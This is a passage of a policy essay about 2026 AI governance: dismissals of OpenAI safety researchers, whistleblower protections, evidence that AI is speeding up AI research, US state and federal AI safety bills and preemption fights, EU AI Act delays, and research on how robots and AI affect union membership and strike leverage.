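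In another letter from 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had already punished Anthropic for refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so the signers were asking their employers to risk government business.

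### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On October 9, OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

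ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its corporate interests.

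Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs to protect its secrets, and the researchers may have broken a rule while trying to do useful safety work. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what information the researchers shared and with whom. A union contract would probably have let an arbitrator examine the evidence, and a licensing board could have judged whether the three had acted professionally. Instead, OpenAI investigated and decided the case alone. The researchers feared that the episode had made their former colleagues less willing to disagree openly. That seems likely whoever was right, because the remaining staff don't know which conversations with an outside evaluator could get them fired.

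### What whistleblower law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives AI staff one of the most specific protections in the United States. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

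These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on older laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct. The act protects only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. METR is a private nonprofit, so even if Korbak's account is right, the act may not have protected what he told METR. The act also doesn't give anyone the right to refuse to work on a model they consider dangerous.

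In the European Union, general whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. Anthropic's planned stock market listing could help its staff, because American law protects employees of listed companies who report that investors have been misled. This protection might cover reports of false statements about safety.

### The threat to leave

Staff can also threaten to quit. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within days, and most of the board left. The staff had great leverage, but they used it to defeat the board that was supposed to oversee the company. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares might have collapsed.

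Companies still compete fiercely for well-known researchers. Turing Post reports that John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left Google for Anthropic and took two colleagues with him, while Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. Such researchers can probably win a lot from an employer. But a researcher who leaves one frontier developer for another also helps the new employer compete, so the threat of leaving does little to restrain the industry. The Hollywood unions avoided this problem because one contract covered all the main studios.

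### AI takes over research work

Researchers' threat to leave works only while companies need them, and AI now does much of their work. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speedup to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check METR's findings.

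Doubling the overall pace of progress would require researchers to work far more than twice as fast, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through both better methods and more computing power for training, so if only methods sped up, they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labor, and researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, guesses that the figure is now about ten, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

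Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI accounts for less of the speedup. Faster researchers would give Anthropic a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. Both arguments depend on simple models of how research works, so neither number is reliable.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on one part of the job, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent wrote all the code for both. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least two of them attempted each of the eight AI research tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37.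 An attempt cost an average of $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

The tasks were small and had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the efficiency of two earlier models fell by roughly half. The experts were also better than the models at telling a real improvement from random variation. Nobody had to choose which problem to work on, which is a large part of a senior researcher's job. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in the 540 model submissions they classified or in the experts' submissions.

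Google DeepMind's figures suggest that it still depends heavily on people. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a human had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and that the company's progress had not sped up significantly. According to FutureSearch, the documentation for the company's Gemini 4 Argon model lists both warning thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. Yet in November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI could be a major factor without a significant speedup if progress would otherwise have slowed.

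The 88 percent figure would stay the same if a code change that once took an engineer a day now took ten minutes of supervision. Coding is also only part of research. In July, METR (2026) calculated that if coding had taken half of Anthropic's staff's time and they now produced eight times as much code, their total output would rise about 2.8 times.

Bargaining power depends on what a company would lose if its staff left, and none of these studies measured that. METR estimated progress with the staff still in place, TasteVal compared models with experts working alone, and DeepMind counted code changes. If AI makes each researcher ten times as productive, a company could lose more when one of them quits, unless the remaining staff can direct the same AI systems to replace the lost work.

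Actual departures would be better evidence, especially how long projects stall after people leave and what companies concede to others who threaten to follow. Google has lost Jumper and Shazeer, yet Kavukcuoglu credits AI with helping it release models faster. So losing one famous researcher may hurt a lab less than the competition for talent suggests. A walkout by hundreds could still do a lab serious harm, but AI staff have never tried one to win a safety rule.

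## AI safety laws and the attempts to override or delay them

State legislatures have written most of the American law on frontier AI models. California's legislature passed a strict bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York enacted milder laws in 2025, and Illinois had one by mid-2026. President Trump and some members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. The broadest attempts failed because they threatened so many laws that governors, musicians and parents all had a reason to object.

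### California's vetoed bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its official sponsors were three advocacy groups with few members: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California, and the youth-led group Encode. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance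 every year from 2026. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million.

The bill's supporters included the actors' union, more than a hundred Hollywood figures, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Anthropic criticized an early version. Legislators then dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue companies that had not yet caused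 harm. After these changes, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous. Computing power is indeed a crude measure of danger, but the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so this probably wasn't his main reason. The AI industry matters a great deal to California's economy, and the companies could threaten to build or hire elsewhere. The bill's supporters had fame and scientific authority, but they couldn't do him serious political harm if he vetoed it.

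### What the enacted laws kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 still banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

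| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No general ban; the developer must publish its safety framework | No general ban; the developer must publish its safety framework |
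| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most important change is who decides whether a model is too dangerous. Under SB 1047, a court could have found that a company took an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, the company writes its own framework and can weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons. The state can penalize the company for breaking the framework or lying about it, but the fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's full duties, and 0.01 percent for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

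Several groups accepted this compromise. Encode and Economic Security Action California stayed on as sponsors, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Meta and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, made mildly favorable comments after Newsom signed SB 53, although some industry groups opposed it to the end. The leading developers had already published frameworks of the kind the law requires, so it added little to their work and made it harder for rivals to operate without one. The revenue threshold also exempted startups from the main duties, which removed one of the best arguments against SB 1047. The sponsors got a law that requires public information about risks and can be strengthened later, but they gave up the provision most likely to stop a dangerous release.

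### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes. But Senate rules require everything in such a bill to affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, which states would have risked losing if they kept regulating AI.

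Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium. They risked losing laws they enforced and could threaten years of lawsuits over which laws it covered. In June, 17 Republican governors also objected. They probably worried Republican senators more than Democratic opponents did, because a governor can stir up opposition to a senator within the party in their home state. Unions and children's groups opposed the moratorium too, and could campaign against anyone who voted for it.

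Musicians had a useful ally in Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who would announce a run for governor a month later. In 2024 her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects performers against AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium that exempted some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. Advocates thought the exemptions were too weak, and she abandoned the deal almost at once. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

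Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. The vote also isn't strong evidence of support for safety rules on frontier models, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act weren't yet law. Those who defeated the moratorium mostly wanted to protect laws about children, deepfakes and consumers, but their victory also left states free to regulate catastrophic risk.

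### Trump's order against state laws

House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill in late 2025, but gave up in early December. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't repeal a state law, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money.

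Trump also called for a federal law to replace state rules, but said it should leave child safety laws alone. Parents had won that exemption, while frontier safety, which had no comparable constituency, did not get one.

State attorneys general have the staff and legal standing to fight such an order in court. Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida also objected that an order can't override a state legislature. The threat did not stop Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after Trump's order. It may still have made other states more cautious, since a legislature that depends on broadband money could decide that an AI bill isn't worth a lawsuit.

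### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would create federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

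According to a document from Trahan's office, the freeze would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. It described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", meaning that federal standards, which state attorneys general could enforce, would replace them. In a Bloomberg Government opinion article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two sponsors argued that a clear national framework could protect people and support innovation.

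The draft federal rules on catastrophic risk would have been stricter than the state laws in some ways. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, as in California, but violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The states had dropped yearly audits from their laws.

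AI safety groups objected to the draft anyway. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little protection to justify preemption. Tech Times also lists labor unions and consumer advocates among the opponents, and reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

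The three-year freeze is longer than the period from SB 1047's introduction to the end of 2026. A state that spotted a new danger in the first year might have had to wait two more to act, unless Congress acted first. On the other hand, a federal law would cover developers everywhere and remain in force if a state repealed its own. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk could reasonably accept the freeze in exchange for audits and daily fines, if the federal government enforced them.

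The narrow freeze was better designed politically than the 2025 moratorium because it left most laws about children and deepfakes alone. If parents and musicians had believed that it did, the frontier laws would have lost some of their most effective defenders. But development and use are hard to separate. A rule requiring companies to train chatbots not to encourage self-harm concerns both, so parents had some reason to keep opposing preemption. Steinhauser appealed to parents directly when he praised state laws on child safety.

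In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk, and impose heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of its stated aims is to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

### The Senate's version

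A bill that Senate negotiators discussed in September 2026 would go further than either state law. It would require companies to design their most capable models with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. In return, the bill would override state AI laws.

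This would revive the main idea of SB 1047 at the national level and let the government decide before a release, instead of a court afterwards. The negotiators were Cruz, Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They hadn't published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

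Klobuchar has leverage because the bill will probably need 60 votes. If Democrats refuse to override state laws without strong federal rules, Republicans who want preemption have to offer them something. Companies that dislike following several states' laws may accept more federal regulation for the same reason. But the 60-vote requirement also helps anyone who wants no federal law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in mid-September, partly because Trump remained opposed to regulation. By October 1, a Republican objection had also blocked an AI safety bill from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

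### The permitting law

The only major bill touching AI that Congress passed that fall, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), was about construction. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) records that Trump signed it on December 3, 2026. The act doesn't override state laws on AI models, though opponents had called it a form of preemption. Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) lists the act's 12 topics, which range from power lines and mining to historic preservation. The one on data centers concerns who pays for their electricity.

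Under the new law, large data centers are supposed to pay for their power and for the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor, estimated that they could pay about $55 billion toward transmission over a decade, about $35 billion more than under the previous policy, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). The law also makes many large projects easier to build. Federal agencies still have to study a project's environmental effects, but a court can no longer halt the project because the study violated the National Environmental Policy Act, according to *Trump signs Mike Lee's bill* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026).

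AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (November 13, 2026) called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry that would preempt the few means local, state and tribal authorities have to hold technology companies to account. This is partly right, because environmental groups and tribes have used lawsuits to delay projects, and the law removes some of that leverage. But it covers projects that involve federal permits, land or money, so a town can probably still refuse to rezone private land for a data center that needs none of these.

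Within hours of the permitting bill's release, its opponents planned to link it to data centers, according to a leaked transcript (Heatmap News, *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers*, 2026). The strategy made sense because most Americans now opposed having a data center nearby, up from 42 percent in Heatmap's polling a year earlier. More than 120 legal scholars also asked House leaders to amend the bill or vote it down (Gumm, *From Data Centers to Silencing Community Voices*, 2026). Oregon's two senators held up a key vote over data centers on public lands (Groetzinger, *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*, 2026).

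The delay lasted about a day. The Senate passed the bill 62 to 33 on November 19, with the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, in favor, and 46 House Democrats later supported it. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the bill split the groups that might have stopped it. Some climate groups wanted power lines for clean energy, and labor unions, including the electricians' union, wanted the work. The provisions on electricity costs also gave legislators something to tell voters angry about data centers.

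### Election money

Companies and investors also tried to influence AI laws by spending money on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that favors light national rules over state laws, began in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Meta separately committed about $65 million to state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The group's leaders are Carson, whose other group had bought the advertisements aimed at Trahan, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Public First hoped to raise at least $50 million, about a quarter of what Leading the Future and Meta had together announced.

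Leading the Future chose Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Its advertisements attacked his past work for the software company Palantir, not his views on AI safety. A well-funded group can therefore punish a legislator for an AI bill without convincing anyone that the bill was bad. The advertisements may also lead legislators in other states to sponsor less politically risky bills.

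The early primaries didn't show that either side's spending could decide a race. In Illinois in March, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina, a committee linked to Public First spent heavily to support Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won renomination. Foushee was the incumbent and Bean was a former member of Congress, so both might have won without the money.

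In November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is now possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue. She notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, while Heatmap News thought fights over data centers had dominated the campaign. Both can be true if voters were thinking about electricity bills and noise rather than frontier models. In that case, the result is weak evidence about support for safety testing. Democrats will have more control over which bills reach a vote, but Trump can still veto them.

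### Orders and promises

AI safety policy is easiest to undo when doing so doesn't require a legislature's approval. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He didn't need a hearing or 60 votes in the Senate, so the order's supporters had no opportunity to pressure lawmakers.

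Parts of the order survived because other people had a use for them. California and New York use its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The government's AI safety institute, which the Biden administration set up around the time of the order, also continued under Trump as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Obernolte and Trahan included the center in their draft, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, and a statute would protect it better than an administration's goodwill.

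Trump later adopted voluntary measures of his own. In June 2026 he signed an order inviting developers to submit new frontier models for government review. On September 29 companies joined him in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring outside auditors.

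Outside audits would go beyond what SB 53 requires, so the accord could improve safety in the short run. A company might also hesitate to break a public promise to a president who has many ways to punish it. But that pressure depends on Trump's continued interest. He or his successor could drop the accord without a vote, and a company could withdraw if its rivals did. No union, insurer or state official has a right to enforce the accord.

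### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, with duties that were to begin in stages. It has a much stronger legal basis than the accord. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules due in August 2026 for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and education. The European Parliament and member governments agreed in 2026 to start these rules in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices in August 2028.

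In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had called for a two-year pause. The Trump administration had also criticized the EU's technology rules. The Commission mainly argued, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Consumer organizations, trade unions and digital rights groups resisted, and more than 120 organizations signed a joint protest against the Commission's wider plan to loosen digital rules. These groups could lobby the Parliament and embarrass the Commission, but companies could warn that Europe would lose investment.

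The delay did not cover the duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These companies have had to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. In the United States, the laws that protect children and performers have had the most defenders. In Europe, unions and consumer groups could not keep the rules on hiring and credit on schedule, while the frontier rules went ahead although they had far fewer supporters. The number of companies that must comply may explain this. Thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers faced the high-risk rules, and many belonged to trade associations that could press their governments for more time. The frontier rules mostly affect a few American companies, which have money and lobbyists in Brussels but few workers or voters in Europe.

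## How AI may change members, money and bargaining power

About 10 percent of workers in the United States belong to a union, and 5.9 percent of those in the private sector do, according to Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism*. Most of the decline in union membership came long before ChatGPT, so AI did not cause it. But AI could further reduce unions' membership and bargaining power, and could also weaken groups that never had many members, such as consumer advocates and professional societies. It is too early to measure most of these effects directly. The closest evidence comes from industrial robots, which have been in factories long enough for researchers to see what happened to unions afterwards.

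### Robots and union members

*Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) tests whether unions lost more members in regions that had specialized in industries that later bought many robots. It covers 15 countries in western Europe from 2002 to 2018. Most of these countries have only national figures for union membership, so the researchers estimated regional ones from surveys and censuses. Their estimates closely match independent regional data from Norway, Finland and the United Kingdom.

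When a region's exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation, its union density fell by 34.4 percent of a standard deviation, or about 0.18 percentage points. That is enough to take a region from 30 percent to 29.82 percent. The drop in points is small because a standard deviation measures typical variation, and here it covers only the small variation left after removing lasting differences between regions and each country's year-to-year changes. Union density in these countries was falling by about 0.38 points a year, so the effect equals roughly half a year's decline.

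Robots weakened unions mainly by changing where people worked. Industries with more union members, such as car manufacturing, installed more robots and then employed a smaller share of the workforce. IZA World of Labor's *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, a summary by the same researchers, says jobs grew instead in retail, hospitality and personal care, where firms are small and workers leave often. Within each industry, robots had no clear effect on union density. European manufacturers cut jobs mostly by hiring fewer people, and existing workers are more likely than new ones to belong to a union.

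In *Unions and robots*, Balcázar (2022) compared 412 US congressional districts between 2004 and 2014. To isolate robot adoption that was unrelated to the districts' own unions, he predicted it from adoption in five European countries. One more robot per thousand workers per year reduced the number of union members in a district by 2.6 percent, or about 700 people, and union density by 0.07 percentage points. It also made members of Congress less likely to vote the way the AFL-CIO wanted.

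Estimates of that last effect vary. The 2022 draft gives two percentage points in its abstract but about 1.2 in its main results. *The Impact of Automation Risk on Union Membership* (Kim, 2025) quotes two points from Balcázar's 2024 version, along with the same 0.07 points for union density. The evidence on money is weaker. In the 2022 draft, workers in districts with more robots were less likely to donate to campaigns, but total contributions from labor showed no statistically significant fall. Robots had no clear effect on strikes either.

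These effects are also small given how slowly companies bought robots. In 18 European countries and the United States, the average number of robots per thousand workers rose from 0.9 in 2002 to 2.5 in 2018, or about 0.1 a year. At that pace, Balcázar's estimate implies that union density would fall by 0.007 points a year, while American union density was falling by about 0.3 points a year.

Balcázar's membership data also have a problem. They come from reports that unions file with the Labor Department, which researchers assign to a district by the address of the union's office. Ahlquist and Thai (2026) found in *How Low Can You Go?* that this method works for states but not for districts. Every local branch of the main pilots' union files from one address in McLean, Virginia, for example, and in some places the reports imply that more than 100 percent of workers belong to a union. When Ahlquist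 and Thai reran a standard analysis of Chinese imports, the estimated effect could change sign depending on how they measured union density. They did not rerun Balcázar's analysis. His results on votes in Congress don't use these reports, but his explanation that robots changed the votes by shrinking unions does.

### The study that found no effect

Haapanala, Parolin and Marx (2022), in *Blame the Robots?*, used surveys of more than 1.5 million people in those 19 countries and reached a different conclusion. After adjusting for age, education, industry and trade, they found that neither robots nor the share of routine tasks in a person's job had a significant effect on union membership. They also calculated that membership would have fallen even more in most countries if the mix of workers and jobs had stayed as it was in 2002, because teachers and health professionals are more likely to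 belong to unions than machine operators.

This seems to contradict Agnolin and colleagues, who found that changes in the mix of jobs hurt unions. But Haapanala and colleagues counted every change in the workforce, whatever caused it. Robots could have pushed some workers into warehouses and shops while other forces, such as an aging population's need for nurses, created unionized jobs in hospitals and schools.

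Their result for robots is also uncertain, because they measured robots for whole countries and had only 19 countries to compare. Their main estimate implies that the robots installed between 2002 and 2018 lowered union density by almost 2 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of nearly 2. The study is good evidence that robots didn't cause most of the decline, but it can't rule out the small effect that Agnolin and colleagues found by comparing regions.

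Researchers also disagree about what happens inside an industry. Kim's undergraduate thesis, which used American survey data instead of union reports, found that one more robot per hundred workers cut an industry's union density by 0.9 to 1.2 points. This is weak evidence against the European result, because the thesis covered only 15 industries and Kim had to match many of them by hand. But American unions may really be more vulnerable than European ones. Haapanala and colleagues concluded from case studies that strong unions can give workers a reason to join by bargaining over new machines, while weak ones can't.

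*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2025) found that when a German plant automated, existing workers were less likely to lose their jobs if they had a works council, an elected body that represents employees. But protecting existing workers can hurt younger ones. *Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) compared 28 democracies and found that as robots spread, industrial jobs for young and less educated workers declined more where unions were strong. A union that protects existing workers can keep nearly all its members for years and still run short when they retire.

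### Why office AI may be different

Robots mostly did the work of people in unionized factories. Today's AI does more of the work of programmers, marketers and financial analysts, few of whom belong to a union in the United States. If AI replaced them, unions would lose few members, and union density, the share of workers who belong to a union, could even rise. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, 100 of them in a union, and AI eliminates 100 nonunion office jobs. Density rises from 10 percent to 11.1 percent, but the union has no more members or money than before.

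Workers in government offices are much more likely to belong to unions than other workers. Balcázar expected robots to have no effect on public-sector unions, because a robot arm can't process a benefit claim, and he found none. An AI system may be able to process one, so the unions that fared best in the last wave of automation could lose more in this one.

AI can also spread faster than robots. A factory has to buy a robot, install it and rebuild the production line around it, while a company can give every office worker the same AI model in a day. Unions have had decades to adapt to robots, but the Hollywood writers had only a few months between the release of ChatGPT and their strike.

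On the other hand, workers who feel threatened may be more likely to join a union. Agnolin and Gonzalez Rostani, in *When Technology Manages*, linked occupations in 15 European countries to different digital technologies from 2012 to 2024. Workers more exposed to machine learning and remote monitoring were more likely to be union members. They also had less autonomy and lower job satisfaction. Workers exposed to food-ordering platforms were less likely to be members. Couriers who work alone for an app have few colleagues to organize with, whatever they think of the technology.

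This is the most relevant evidence so far, but it doesn't show that AI makes people join unions. Large employers may be more likely both to use machine learning and to have a union. The data also end in 2024, before AI could do most of what it does now. Becher and Stegmueller argue in *Machines Against Workers?* that even the effect of robots varies from place to place, so an average can hide both gains and losses. The same is probably true of AI.

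Unions can still offer workers some protection against new technology. Agnolin and Gonzalez Rostani also examined more than 40,000 Canadian union contracts and found provisions on training, health and safety, and advance notice before technology displaces workers. Equitable Growth cites a study that found union members are better protected against AI than other workers. If nonunion workers notice this difference, some of them may want a union too.

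### What a strike costs the employer

A union can keep all its members and still lose leverage if the employer can operate without them. One estimate of what a strike costs a company per day is the value of its daily output multiplied by the share that the strikers produce and by the share of their work that AI can't do.

In this invented example, a company produces $1 million worth of services a day, and the workers who strike normally produce 80 percent of it. If AI can't do any of their work, the strike costs the company $1 million × 0.8 = $800,000 a day. If AI can do 70 percent of their work, the strike costs $1 million × 0.8 × 0.3 = $240,000 a day. The strikers together give up $300,000 a day in pay. Without AI, the company loses far more than they do, but with AI it loses less and can probably wait until they run out of savings.

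| Situation | Company's loss per day | Company's loss for each $1 of pay the strikers give up |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't do the strikers' work | $800,000 | $2.67 |
| AI does 70% of it | $240,000 | $0.80 |
| AI does 70%, but customers get nothing without the other 30% | $800,000 | $2.67 |

The simple formula goes wrong in the last row because it works only if the company can sell whatever AI produces, and many products are worthless until somebody finishes them. If AI writes 70 percent of a legal brief and only the striking lawyers can complete and file it, the client has no brief. The strikers' bargaining power depends on whether the remaining work is essential and how quickly the company can find someone else to do it.

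AI may give more power to a few workers while taking it away from many. In October 2024 more than 47,000 American dockworkers went on strike, partly over semi-automated cranes. As long as ships need some people to unload them, those people can stop a port, even if machines do most of the work. Technicians who keep a data center running may have similar power. But a small group may use its power to raise its own pay, as the building trades have mostly used theirs to secure jobs. A safety campaign benefits more when thousands of ordinary members have leverage and share the hazard.

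Unions can also bargain for a contract clause that stops employers from replacing strikers with AI, as the actors did in 2026. Such a clause is most valuable if unions win it early, because an employer has little reason to agree to it once AI can do the work.

### Dues and political money

Losing members cuts a union's political budget by a larger percentage than its total budget. In another invented example, a union collects $6 million a year in dues. It has $4 million in fixed costs for offices, lawyers and staff who handle members' complaints, which leaves $2 million for politics. If it loses 20 percent of its members, dues fall to $4.8 million. After fixed costs, only $0.8 million is left for politics, a cut of 60 percent.

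The union could avoid the cut by raising dues by a quarter, but this might drive more members away. It could also merge with another union or use AI to cut administrative costs. To restore the political budget, it would have to cut fixed costs by 30 percent, to $2.8 million. That may be possible if much of the money goes to bookkeeping and routine legal work. Unions have often cut political spending first. Agnolin and colleagues cite research showing that as American unions weakened, they put more of their resources into keeping members and less into campaigns.

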